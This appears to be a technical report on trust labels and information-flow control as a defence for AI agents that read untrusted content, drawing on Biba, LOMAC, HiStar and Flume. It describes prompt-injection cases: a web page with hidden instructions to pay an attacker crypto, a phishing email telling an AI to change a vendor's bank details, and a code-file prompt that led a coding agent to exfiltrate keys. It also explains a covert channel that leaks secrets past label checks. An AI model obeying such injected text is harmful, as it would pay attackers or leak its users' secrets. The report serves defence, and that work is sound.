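# Trust labels on processes for AI agents that read untrusted content: the contamination rule and promotion by sanitisation

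## Why agents that read untrusted content need trust labels

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can read data, call tools such as a browser or a payment service, and choose its next step from the results. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, such as web pages, incoming emails and files in public code repositories. In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read while it works for someone else, and the agent may carry them out with the user's permissions. The US standards agency NIST also calls this agent hijacking. Trust labels are one defence. Software outside the model labels every piece of data and every running program according to where its inputs came from, and stops any program that untrusted data may have influenced from making payments, sending messages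 or taking similar actions.

### An attack and its cause

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports a working example of indirect prompt injection that the security company Zscaler found on the open web. A website offered a Python library called requests-secure-v2, and its operators had filled the page with keywords to raise its search ranking. Human visitors saw a request to pay for a "developer key". The page also contained text positioned off the screen, which people couldn't see but an agent reading the page's source could. This text gave step-by-step instructions for paying the fee, with code to send 0.0012 ether to the attacker's wallet.

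Zscaler then gave a test agent a browser and a cryptocurrency payment tool, asked it to help developers with coding problems, and ran it on 26 language models. The agent paid when running on four of them (two Llama models and two Gemini models), according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The attempt is live, but no theft is confirmed, because the wallet had received some payments but none for the amount on the page.

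Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens, and computes a likely next token from all of it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and make the database treat whatever the visitor types as a value. Language models have no equivalent way to keep instructions separate from data.

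Developers mark the parts of that sequence with role tags that show whether text came from the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool output less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well a model's internal activations reflect these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the activations, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied it to text whose style and tag disagreed, it classified the text by style, identifying text written like a user's request as user text even inside the tag for tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

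Models differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a public competition designed with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that some attacks succeeded against every model. Late in 2026 the company opened a public tracker of test results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

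The lower figure may be good enough for an agent that only summarises news, but it isn't for one that can make payments, because the attacker decides how many companies to write to. If the 2.3% carried over to a thousand companies, each receiving fifteen attempts, about 23 of their agents would comply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, still described injection as an unsolved architectural problem at a 2026 conference.

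An attacker can manipulate an agent through untrusted content even if its model never obeys an instruction in an email. An invoice can contain a false account number and no instructions, and an agent that copies the number into a payment has done what the attacker wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego, NVIDIA and other institutions, argues that attackers can still poison the arguments of a tool call when instructions are separated from data. The researchers propose treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and enforcing the security rules outside it. They accept that better models reduce the number of successful attacks, but they object to making the model's own judgement the only barrier.

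A list of permitted commands is one such outside rule, but it is too coarse. In a case the same researchers analyse, a prompt hidden in a code file led the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out with the network command ping, which the product allowed without human approval. Ping is harmless when the developer wants it, so the enforcing software needs labels showing whose data influenced each call to tell harmless calls from harmful ones.

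### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers label data for two purposes. An integrity label records how much the data's source should be trusted, so it determines who may influence an action. A confidentiality label records who may learn the data.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates confidentiality with an assistant that answers email for a user, Alex. Alex has a message from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who has no right to see the figures. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply that draws on both may therefore go only to Alex, the one person allowed to read both. Even without an attacker, the assistant could leak the figures to Marco simply by trying to be helpful.

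The two properties vary independently. A public web page is neither secret nor trustworthy, while a company's list of its suppliers' bank accounts may be both. Many attacks involve both properties. In the theft of keys through ping, the attacker first influenced an action and then learned a secret through it. An integrity rule could have stopped that theft at the first step, but it would not have prevented the innocent leak to Marco. From here on, "trust labels" means integrity labels.

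### Processes, labels and the join

A process is a running unit of computation with its own state. One session of an agent can be one process. Every read, write, message and action by a process must pass through the kernel, which is trusted code. In an ordinary computer, the kernel is the core of the operating system; for an agent, it can also be the software between the model and its tools. To enforce trust labels, the kernel compares labels and does not interpret content, so the wording of an email cannot change what it allows.

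That protection holds only if the kernel works correctly and cannot be bypassed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the usual term, trusted computing base, for the components whose failure would break the protection. These include the kernel, the policy and the labels, but not the language model.

The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The notation a ⊑ b means that data with label a may flow to a place with label b. This report uses the convention T ⊑ U. Trusted data, such as the user's request, may flow into an untrusted process because it does no harm there, but untrusted data may not flow into a process that must stay trusted.

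The relation ⊑ is a partial order, which means that a ⊑ a for every label a, that a ⊑ c whenever a ⊑ b and b ⊑ c, and that a and b are the same label whenever a ⊑ b and b ⊑ a. A partial order can leave two labels unordered, which cannot happen with only T and U but does happen in richer schemes.

When a process combines data labelled a and b, the result gets their join, written a ⊔ b, which is the lowest label at or above both. If the result's label were not at or above both, combining data could remove a restriction. Choosing the lowest such label avoids adding restrictions that the inputs did not require. With only two labels, a small table can list every join.

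| ⊔ | T | U |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | U |
| **U** | U | U |

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, no matter how much trusted data is added or in what order the inputs arrive.

A richer scheme might record which untrusted sources have contributed. Its labels are sets. The empty set corresponds to T, {email} marks data that came from email, and {web} marks data from the web. Neither {email} nor {web} lies above the other, and their join is the union, {email, web}. Dorothy Denning brought this kind of structure into computer security in 1976, when she proposed arranging labels in a lattice, an order in which any two labels have a join and also a greatest label below both. This suits a kernel because it can decide whether to allow any flow by comparing two labels, and label any combination by a join, without analysing what the program did with the data.

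Older work on integrity often orders labels the opposite way. Kenneth Biba's integrity model from the 1970s and the papers on Flume, a 2007 research system that labels operating-system processes, place more trusted labels higher, so mixing data moves a label down. Both conventions permit the same flows, but using a formula from one in the other without reversing it gets the rule backwards.

### The invoice example

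Suppose a user asks an office assistant to pay this morning's invoice from a known supplier. The invoice arrived by email, and the company keeps a register of its suppliers and their bank accounts. The assistant has three processes. A planner receives the user's request and may make payments. A mail reader opens the email. A sanitiser has the privilege to check or rebuild untrusted data and output the result as trusted. This report calls that operation promotion ("endorsement" in the research literature).

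An attack on an AI agent can arrive in an ordinary invoice email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security company Barracuda described one containing a hidden block of instructions for the AI summarising it to add a fake priority action changing the vendor's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary would wire the money to the attacker. If an agent can make payments itself, the attacker doesn't need to deceive an employee.

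The data start with these labels:

| Data | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | T | It comes from the user's own authenticated session |
| The supplier register | T | Only authorised staff can change it |
| The email with the invoice | U | Anyone can send an email |

All three processes start at T because none of them has read anything untrusted yet. The label means only that no outsider's text has had the chance to influence the process. It doesn't guarantee that the language model inside will act correctly, so a planner labelled T can still misread a request or make the same payment twice.

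Labels depend on the source of the data, regardless of its content. An email that opens with "approved by the finance director" is U, and so is an honest invoice from the real supplier. Microsoft describes a version of GitHub's connector for agents that works this way. It labels text from public repositories untrusted and text from private ones trusted, without inspecting the wording. A private repository may still contain something that an employee pasted from the web, and this rule would label it trusted, so the scheme's reliability depends on the rule that assigns the first label.

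"Source" here has to mean something the kernel can establish for itself. The sender's address on an email doesn't qualify, because the sender supplies it. Barracuda's main sample showed the same mailbox as sender and recipient, came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, all of which helped it pass reputation-based filters. A kernel that labels by channel ignores these signs and labels the message U because it came from outside through the mail server.

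### What the labels should guarantee

A consequential action is one that the policy allows only for a trusted process or with trusted arguments. In the example, the payment is the consequential action. The scheme is meant to prevent untrusted data from influencing such actions except through an authorised promotion.

"Influence" needs a definition, and computer scientists have had one since 1982, when Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described a property called noninterference. They had secrets in mind. A system has the property if the outputs that an ordinary user sees stay the same whatever the secret inputs are, since someone who sees no difference can learn nothing. For integrity the roles change places: the consequential actions must stay the same whatever the untrusted inputs are. Write *t* for the trusted inputs, *u* and *u′* for any two versions of the untrusted ones, and *A* for the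 consequential actions that follow. Noninterference then requires

A(t, u) = A(t, u′).

Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so for an agent the two sides should be read as probabilities. Replacing one email with another must not make any payment more or less likely.

This is stronger than a ban on obeying hidden commands because it also rules out the false account number, and nobody has to decide whether a sentence is an instruction.

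Noninterference is also too strong for the task. Suppose the invoice is for €400 and someone changes it to €4,000. The assistant would have to pay the same sum in both cases, and also if no invoice had arrived. It could pay a fixed monthly fee from the register but not the amount on the invoice, which is what the user asked for. The same problem arises with confidentiality, because a login screen must respond differently to right and wrong passwords, which reveals a little about the correct password.

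Noninterference therefore serves as the ideal from which a policy permits named exceptions. In the example, the policy might authorise the sanitiser to promote one thing, the amount due, while the account number comes from the supplier register. If *s(u)* stands for what the sanitiser promotes from email *u*, the requirement becomes

A(t, u) = A(t, u′) whenever s(u) = s(u′).

Two emails that yield the same amount must lead to the same payment, whatever else they contain. A hidden paragraph about new bank details then has no effect on the payment. But the sender can still choose the amount, and €4,000 will count as trusted once promoted, whether or not the company owes it.

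## How the contamination rule changes a process's label

Except in promotion, a label changes only when data moves. Data moves when a process reads a file, sends a message, starts another process or calls a tool. The kernel treats each of these actions as an event. It compares the labels involved, then updates a label, leaves the labels unchanged or refuses the event.

### The rule for each event

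L(p) is the label of a process p, and L(x) is the label of an object x, such as a file or an email. Each action a has a limit M(a), the highest label a process can have and still take that action. A payment has the limit T. Saving a draft that a person will check before sending might have the limit U.

| Event | Condition | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| p reads x | None | L(p) becomes L(p) ⊔ L(x) |
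| p writes to x | None if x's label may change; otherwise L(p) ⊑ L(x) | L(x) becomes L(x) ⊔ L(p) |
| p sends a message to q | None if q's label may change; otherwise L(p) ⊑ L(q) | L(q) becomes L(q) ⊔ L(p) |
| p starts a process c from program file f | None | L(c) is L(p) ⊔ L(f) |
| p takes action a | L(p) ⊑ M(a) | No change |

If the condition fails, the kernel blocks the event and no data moves. A child process inherits its parent's label because the parent chooses what the child works on. The program file's label also affects the process's label, because running a program means reading its instructions. A tool's reply counts as a separate read and has the label of its source.

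Kenneth Biba devised the rule for reads and published it in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. He called it the low-water mark policy because a process's label records the least trusted thing the process has read so far. His order runs opposite to the one used here, so the join is a minimum.

The designer has to choose which objects can change label when a process writes to them. The supplier register shouldn't, because the mail reader could then overwrite a supplier's account number, and the register would become U. The planner would become U on reading it and could no longer pay. No money would go to the wrong account, but the company would have lost the correct number. Biba considered a version of his policy in which every object's label could change this way, and judged it unsuitable because it reveals improper changes without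 preventing them. A changeable label does suit a scratch file whose old contents nobody needs.

A function call that returns an answer sends data in both directions. The planner, at T, may ask the mail reader, at U, for a summary, because trusted data may flow into an untrusted process. The summary then flows back to the planner and contaminates it. Even a bare "done" would contaminate the planner, since an attacker who controls the mail reader can decide whether and when to send it.

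### The invoice example in two orders

The order of events can decide whether the kernel allows an action. Suppose the supplier register lists a fixed monthly fee of €400, so the planner can pay without opening the invoice. The user asks the planner to pay the fee and report anything new from the supplier.

| Run | Event | Mail reader | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email first | Planner reads the request and the register, both T | T | T |
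| | Mail reader opens the email, labelled U | U | T |
| | Mail reader sends the planner a summary | U | U |
| | Planner requests the payment: **refused**, since U ⊑ T is false | U | U |
| Payment first | Planner reads the request and the register, both T | T | T |
| | Planner requests the payment: **allowed**, since T ⊑ T | T | T |
| | Mail reader opens the email, labelled U | U | T |
| | Mail reader sends the planner a summary | U | U |

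The email can be the same honest message in both runs. Paying first is safe because no outsider's text had reached the planner when it paid. Once the email reaches it, the planner can still report to the user but can't make a second payment. Changing the order doesn't make the original task possible, because the amount is on the invoice and the planner needs the email before it can pay.

The first run also falls short of noninterference. The payment would have gone through if no email had arrived, so an outsider changed what the assistant did. Contaminating the planner can stop a payment but can't cause one or determine its recipient. For most companies, a missed payment is better than one an outsider controls, but anyone who can send email can still easily disrupt the assistant.

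### Why reading counts even if the model ignored the text

The planner in the first run becomes U even if it ignored everything in the summary, because the kernel can't verify that it did. Noninterference depends on what would have happened with a different email, and the kernel can observe only the run that took place. A model's statement that it ignored some text doesn't prove that it did, because the model produced the statement after reading the text.

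The Linux security module described in *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) also can't distinguish a program that still works properly after reading untrusted data from one that the data has compromised, so it treats both as compromised. This caution is more justified for language models, because every token in the context can affect the next one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies Biba's rule to agents, so that reading untrusted data lowers an agent's integrity level and an agent at the lower level may not authorise a high-integrity action. It cites measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made models keep instructions and data apart.

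Deleting the email from the agent's context doesn't restore T either, because the model may already have written a plan or a note influenced by the email, and that text stays in the session. Small pieces of data can also contaminate a process. An outsider can change the number of unread messages, so a planner that reads that number has read untrusted data.

### What the rules guarantee

A process or object is *exposed* once untrusted data has reached it through a chain of completed events. An outside email is exposed on arrival. A process becomes exposed when it reads an exposed object or receives a message from an exposed process. An object becomes exposed when an exposed process creates it or writes to it. A new process is exposed from the start if its parent or its program file is exposed. In a system without promotion, one can prove by induction that every exposed process and object has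 the label U after every event.

Before the first event, only the untrusted inputs are exposed, and they carry U. Now assume that the claim holds after n events, and take each kind of event that could come next:

- **Arrival.** New untrusted data enters the system with the label U.
- **Read.** If x is exposed, L(x) is U by assumption, so L(p) ⊔ L(x) is U.
- **Write or message.** If the sender is exposed, its label is U. A receiver whose label can change becomes U. For any other receiver the kernel requires U ⊑ L(receiver), which holds only if the receiver already carries U.
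- **New process.** If the parent or the program file is exposed, one of the joined labels is U, so the child's label is U.
- **Action.** No label changes.

No event changes a label from U back to T, so everything exposed earlier is still labelled U, and the claim holds after event n + 1. Only a process labelled T can make a payment, so no exposed process can make one.

A process at U hasn't necessarily come under attack. It may have read only honest invoices, and the kernel will refuse its payments anyway.

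The 1977 report proves a similar theorem for a chain of any length, in which one process reads a file and writes a second, another process reads the second file and writes a third, and so on. The last file can't have a more trusted label than the first. The proof assumes that each access finishes before another access to the same object begins. Early versions of Fraser's module broke a similar assumption. The module copied a file name from a program's memory and checked it, then the Linux kernel copied the name again and opened the file. The program could change the name between the two copies and open a file the module would have refused. Fraser fixed this by passing the checked copy to the kernel.

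The guarantee also requires the kernel to monitor every channel. Fraser's module mediated ordinary reads and writes, but a program could map a file into its memory and change it there without calling the kernel again. Shared memory and message queues also lacked sufficient controls. An agent runtime has the same gap if two sessions share a folder or long-term memory that the runtime doesn't label.

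The proof fails at its first step if source labels are wrong. For example, Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES, a system that tracks labels through an agent's plan, treats unlabelled data as trusted. If a developer forgets to label one tool's output, untrusted data can enter as T, and the kernel's later reasoning is useless even though each step is correct. If missing labels defaulted to U, the same mistake would lead to lost work instead.

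Even if all these assumptions hold, an outsider can still influence a trusted process in one way, because the process may detect that something *didn't* happen. If a reminder service at T acts whenever the planner fails to pay, an outsider can trigger the reminder by contaminating the planner, without sending the service any data. HiStar and Flume, two research operating systems, avoid automatic label changes of this kind by making a process request each change explicitly.

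### Labels move one way and then settle

Each event either leaves a label unchanged or moves it up the order. With two labels, each process or object can change label at most once, so a system of n processes and objects has at most n label changes, however long it runs. Each process or file created later adds at most one more. If the set of processes and objects is fixed, the labels must therefore eventually stop changing, even if reads and writes continue.

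According to the 1977 report, if every object's label can change and the processes share files freely, the labels can settle with every process and object at the least trusted label that any of them has touched. How soon that happens depends on how much they share. A contaminated process can recover only by being restarted, according to the same report. For an agent, this means a new session, which a trusted process must start because a session started by the contaminated one would inherit U. The new session will also drop to U if it reads the old session's notes.

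*Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (Shan, 2016) limits how taint spreads in an older Linux kernel. The kernel marks a process as tainted when it uses an unprotected network connection, when a tainted process starts it or sends it a message, or when it runs a tainted program. A tainted process passes the mark to the executable files it writes, but not to ordinary data files. Shan reasoned that marking every file would taint a very large number of them, and that an intruder could exploit this to overload the system. Instead, the kernel protects important configuration and data files from tainted processes.

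This shortcut is sensible for conventional software, since most data files don't determine what a program does next. It would be unsafe for an agent, because a plain text file can carry instructions to a language model. A tainted session could leave an unmarked note that influences what a trusted session does.

### Biba's three policies

Biba considered three policies for when a trusted process tries to read untrusted data. The system can lower the process's label, refuse the read, or allow the read without changing the label. All three stop an untrusted process from writing to trusted objects, but they differ in how they handle *indirect* sabotage, in which a trusted process does the damage after reading something an attacker supplied.

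**Strict integrity** refuses the read unless L(x) ⊑ L(p), and labels stay fixed. The planner never receives the summary, so it remains at T and can still pay the monthly fee. This policy prevents both direct and indirect sabotage, and recovery is easy because the process gets an error and carries on. But much of the system becomes unreadable to trusted processes. Someone also has to decide in advance which processes will need untrusted data and start them at U, as Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* notes. The name "Biba model" now usually refers to this policy.

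**The low-water mark** policy lets a process read untrusted content, then lowers the process's label. It gives the same protection against sabotage and needs no advance decision, since a process keeps its privileges until it reads something untrusted. But that read can leave the process unable to finish its work. Biba called the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable" in practice, because each read can shrink the set of objects a program may modify.

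**The ring policy** allows the read and doesn't change the process's label. The planner reads the summary, stays at T and may still pay. This is the most flexible of the three policies because everything stays readable and no process loses a privilege. But it blocks only direct sabotage, so each trusted program has to validate its own inputs. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, the ring policy assumes that processes handle their inputs correctly, while the low-water mark assumes that a source may contaminate the process that reads it.

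An agent whose permissions depend only on which user started it effectively follows the ring policy. That policy may be reasonable for a short program that someone has verified, but it is a poor fit for a language model, whose handling of hostile input is in doubt.

### LOMAC

LOMAC, the Linux module that Fraser described, applied the low-water mark to ordinary computers. Its two levels, high and low, correspond to T and U. System programs, their libraries and the configuration files in /etc are high, while users' files and downloads are low. Processes can drop from high to low, but files never change level, so the kernel blocks low processes from modifying high files.

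The module treats each network connection as a low file, so a web server drops to low when it receives its first message from outside. The module therefore doesn't need a list of dangerous programs. The same rule separates ordinary users from the administrator. The login program runs at high and starts a command shell for the user. An ordinary user's shell immediately reads settings from that user's own files, which are low, so the shell drops to low and every program it then starts begins at low. The administrator's shell stays high because the administrator's home directory is high.

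Some necessary programs can't work under this rule. The system logger has to copy messages from low processes into a high log file, and the program that obtains network settings has to write data from a remote server into /etc. LOMAC exempts a short list of such programs from being lowered. If an attacker compromises one of them while it runs at high, LOMAC won't stop the damage. The list also includes a tool that lets an administrator promote a low file, such as a downloaded software update, by copying it into the high area. The administrator acts as the sanitiser, presumably by checking the file first.

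Building the Linux kernel took only 3.1% longer with LOMAC, although some operations that depend heavily on the kernel slowed by up to 16.4%. Fraser didn't formally study usability, but he tested it by accident when he reinstalled the module on his chief scientist's computer and forgot to mention it. After 11 days the scientist hadn't noticed, though he had used the machine only lightly.

FreeBSD's *mac_lomac* (2012), the manual for a later version, describes grades from 0 to 65,535 in place of the two levels. When a process reads an object with a lower grade than its own, the system lowers the process's grade. A process may also have a range within which it can change its own grade, so a program can run at a low grade for a while and rise again. Contamination also lowers the top of that range, so the process cannot return to its earlier grade.

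### Self-revocation

*Self-revocation* occurs when a process loses access to its own files or channels because of something it read. In *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)*, a message to a FreeBSD mailing list, Fraser (2000) describes a case from early LOMAC prototypes. An administrator would run ps, which lists running programs, and pipe its output to less, which displays text a page at a time. Both programs and the pipe started at high. While collecting its list, ps read some low files and dropped to low. The kernel then blocked it from writing to the high pipe, so less had nothing useful to show.

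The refusal is correct under the rules, and the kernel can't enforce it by checking labels only when a process opens a file. Suppose the planner opens the supplier register for writing while the planner is at T, and then reads the email. Without another check, it could write the attacker's account number through the file it already had open. LOMAC therefore compares labels at every read and write that it mediates. A process can access a file mapped into memory without making a read or write call that LOMAC could check, so the FreeBSD version can withdraw that access when it lowers the process's label.

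Self-revocation is awkward because programmers expect access to a file to be refused when a program opens it, not halfway through its work. With an agent, a late refusal could do harm. Suppose the planner pays the €400, reads the mail reader's summary and then tries to record the payment in a trusted ledger, but the kernel refuses the write. The next day's session starts at T, finds no record of the payment and may pay again.

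Fraser's remedy was to treat the programs in one pipeline as a single process. When ps dropped to a lower label, less did too, and data could flow between them again. This worked for pipelines typed into a shell but caused trouble with some scheduled jobs. Grouping programs this way also wouldn't help with the ledger, which has to stay a trusted file.

In *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) also treat self-revocation as the main drawback of letting labels change. Their design, which the Secure Systems Lab calls SRFD, tracks which files and channels a process is using and refuses to open a less trusted file if reading it would cut the process off from any of them. The failure then comes earlier, while the process is still at its old level and can handle it as an ordinary error. In the ledger example, the planner would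 be refused the summary, record the payment, close the ledger and try again. The process must give up its trusted outputs before it can read the untrusted file, so some tasks still can't finish.

### Labels that name their sources

The same rules work when labels are sets of untrusted sources and the join is set union. An action's limit is then the set of sources that are allowed to influence it, and the kernel permits the action if the limit contains every source in the process's label.

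Suppose the planner's label starts as the empty set, ∅. Payments have the limit ∅. Saving a draft reply in the mailbox has the limit {email}, because the company accepts that incoming mail will influence its replies.

| Event | Planner's label | Payment | Draft reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∅ | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reads the mail reader's summary | {email} | Refused | Allowed |
| Reads a page on the supplier's website | {email, web} | Refused | Refused |

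With only T and U, the company would have to forbid the draft after any untrusted read or allow it after every one.

The same proof works for each source separately. For the source *web*, every case still holds when "carries U" is replaced with "has *web* in its label". With k sources, a process's label can grow at most k times, so the labels still eventually stop changing.

Biba's labels also contained sets, along with an overall grade, but the sets listed the areas in which a process was *trusted*, such as logistics or budget control. When a process trusted in both areas reads a file trusted only for logistics, it remains trusted for logistics but not for budget control. The set of trusted areas therefore shrinks by intersection as data mixes, instead of growing by union as a set of untrusted sources does.

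## How an operating-system kernel enforces labels without reading content

The rules for reads, messages and actions depend only on labels. When the mail reader sends the planner a summary, the kernel looks up the labels of both processes and checks whether information may flow from the sender's label to the receiver's. The result is the same whether the message contains a genuine invoice, a compressed file or a hidden instruction.

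The kernel can also confine programs that nobody has checked. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer et al., 2006) gives the example of ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner. ClamAV has more than 40,000 lines of code and needs updates at short notice, so users can't audit each version before they run it. They don't need to audit it on HiStar, the paper's research operating system, because the kernel controls where the scanner's output can go regardless of what its code does.

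### What the kernel needs

The kernel must check every path between processes, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. On Linux, for example, a hostile scanner can pass data to a cooperating process by writing a temporary file, locking parts of a shared file in a pattern, changing its own title in the list of running programs, or varying how much memory it uses. A kernel that checks only network connections would miss all of these.

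Checks inside the application are even easier to miss. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) examined MoinMoin, a wiki program with 91,000 lines of code. The program checked read permission in 41 places across 22 modules and write permission in 19 places across 12. Public records showed at least five recent bugs that let people bypass these checks.

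Processes must also be unable to forge labels, so the kernel keeps the labels in its own memory. A process can only request a change, which the kernel may refuse.

Finally, the trusted computing base should be small enough for people to check. HiStar's kernel has about 15,200 lines of C. Krohn and colleagues' Flume adds about 21,500 lines to an ordinary Linux system, and its trusted computing base also includes Linux itself. Building on Linux makes existing software much easier to run, but a bug that gives an attacker administrator rights on Linux also defeats Flume.

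### Asbestos and automatic contamination

Asbestos is an experimental operating system that Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, presented in 2005. Each process has two labels. The *send label* records how contaminated the process is now, and the *receive label* sets the most contamination it will accept. The kernel delivers a message from p to q only if

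send(p) ⊑ receive(q),

and on delivery it changes q's send label to

send(q) ⊔ send(p).

The second formula is the contamination rule for messages. A process can use its receive label to refuse messages that would contaminate it. If the planner's receive label is T, the kernel drops the mail reader's summary, so the planner stays trusted.

An Asbestos label can cover any number of categories, with a level from 0 to 3 for each, and any process can create a category. The paper shows how one category can protect system files from the internet. The process that handles the network starts at level 2 in this category, while everything else starts at level 1. The file server accepts a write to a system file only from a process at level 1 or below. A program that receives data from the network rises to level 2 and can no longer change system files, so levels 1 and 2 correspond to T and U.

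A process can also have the special level ⋆, below 0, in a category. Contamination in that category doesn't change the process's label, and the process can lower the levels of other processes there. This is the privilege to promote, and a process gets it automatically for every category it creates.

The researchers tested Asbestos with a web server that keeps users' data apart. A single process that handled every user's requests would soon pick up every user's contamination and be unable to reply to any of them. Asbestos therefore lets one program split into *event processes*, each with its own labels and a private copy of any memory it changes. The code that produces pages does not have to be trusted, but the network process, the login service, the database interface and the component that distributes requests must be.

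Each stored user session took about 1.5 memory pages (6 kilobytes). With one session, the server handled more requests per second than a standard Apache server that started a separate program for each request. With 10,000 sessions, it handled about half as many as Apache. The slowdown came partly from the labels, since some trusted components then had labels with more than 20,000 entries, and longer labels took longer to compare. Apache did less work in this test because it didn't log users in or isolate them.

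### How a label change can carry information

Automatic contamination has a flaw, because a process's label affects which messages it can send, and other processes can notice when a message fails to arrive. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, show how two cooperating programs can use this to leak a secret. (DIFC stands for decentralised information flow control, in which any process can create its own categories.)

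Suppose that process p knows the secret bits 01 and that process q may not learn them. The attack has four steps:

1. q starts two helpers, neither of which has seen the secret, and writes down 00 as its first guess.
2. p sends a message to helper 1 because the first bit is 0. It sends nothing to helper 2 because the second bit is 1.
3. The kernel contaminates helper 1, which therefore stays silent, because a message from it would contaminate q too.
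4. Helper 2 waits for a fixed time, receives nothing and sends q a "1". q changes its second bit and now has 01.

The kernel applied every rule correctly, and q's label never changed. With n helpers, the programs can leak n bits in each waiting period. Efstathopoulos and colleagues had already described a version of this channel in the Asbestos paper. They thought limiting how fast programs could start new processes would contain it, and they expected event processes to help because fewer of them run at once. But Krohn, who worked on both papers, and Tromer concluded that the channel could carry kilobits per second because event processes are so quick to create.

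The same channel weakens trust labels. Suppose a budget checker labelled T examines every planned payment, and the planner pays unless the checker objects within an hour. The planner accepts messages only from processes labelled T. An attacker who controls the mail reader can block an objection by sending the checker any message, because receiving it drops the checker to U. The planner then makes the payment while still labelled T.

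The leak of a secret is harder to prevent than the attack on the payment, because it needs two hostile programs that have agreed on a code, and an attacker can supply both. The attack on the payment works only if a trusted program treats silence as permission, so the company can avoid it through careful design. The checker could also set its own receive label to T, as the Asbestos web server does wherever it doesn't need automatic contamination.

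HiStar and Flume remove the channel by changing a process's label only when the process asks. Each helper must therefore choose its label before it knows whether a message is coming. If it accepts the contaminating label, it can receive p's message but can't report to q. If it keeps its old label, it can report to q but receives nothing from p. Its report can't depend on the secret in either case. The budget checker likewise stays at T, so the mail reader's message never reaches it.

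Explicit label changes also prevent an outsider's email from stopping the monthly payment, which it could do under the low-water mark rule by contaminating the planner. If the planner has to request U before it can receive the summary, it can finish paying first, and nothing in the email affects when it makes the request. However, somebody has to write the request into the program or set the right label when the program starts. An ordinary program that isn't written to handle labels will fail to receive the data.

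### HiStar and labels on every kernel object

HiStar's designers tried to make complete mediation easier by limiting the kernel to six kinds of object: memory segments, address spaces, threads (running sequences of instructions), gates for calling another program, containers that work like folders, and devices. An untrusted library builds files, processes and user accounts from these objects. Every object has a label that is fixed at creation, except that a thread can change its own.

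The 2011 journal version of *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* describes these labels as sets of categories. A secrecy category marks private data, and an integrity category marks data from a trusted source. Data can flow from A to B only if B has all of A's secrecy categories and A has all of B's integrity categories. A thread can *own* a category, and the kernel then ignores that category when it checks the thread's operations.

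In the virus scanner example, a user's files carry one secrecy category and one integrity category. The scanner has the secrecy category, so it can read the files, but anything it writes stays private and can't go to the network. It lacks the integrity category, so it can't alter the files. A 110-line program called wrap starts the scanner, owns the secrecy category and passes the result to the user's screen. Checking whether the scanner can leak private files requires auditing wrap and the kernel, but not the scanner's 40,000 lines.

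HiStar allows a write only if data may flow in both directions, because a program that writes to a file usually learns whether the write succeeded. A planner at T therefore couldn't write to a file at U unless it owned the relevant category, even though sending trusted data to an untrusted place does no harm in itself. Refusing access to an object also reveals something about the object's label, so HiStar protects each label with the label of the container that holds the object.

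HiStar can also track data from the internet by having its network device mark all incoming data with a category. The paper suggests that users might remove the mark once a file passes a virus check. This is promotion by sanitisation, and its value depends on what the check detects. A virus scanner may be good enough for a spreadsheet that a person will open, but it isn't designed to reject a text file containing instructions to a language model.

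Zeldovich and colleagues compared HiStar with Linux on identical computers. Passing a short message between two processes and back took 3.11 microseconds on HiStar and 4.32 on Linux. Creating 10,000 small files took almost the same time on both when each file didn't have to be written to disk immediately. Starting a small program in the usual Unix way took 1.35 milliseconds on HiStar and 0.18 on Linux, because HiStar's library needed 317 calls to the kernel and Linux needed 9. These figures compare two whole operating systems, so they don't isolate the time spent checking labels.

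### Flume's rules

HiStar requires a new operating system, but Flume applies the same ideas to ordinary Linux processes, files and pipes. A program called the reference monitor keeps the labels, and a small addition to the Linux kernel stops confined processes from making most system calls directly. They must ask the monitor to open a file or start another process, and the monitor checks the labels first.

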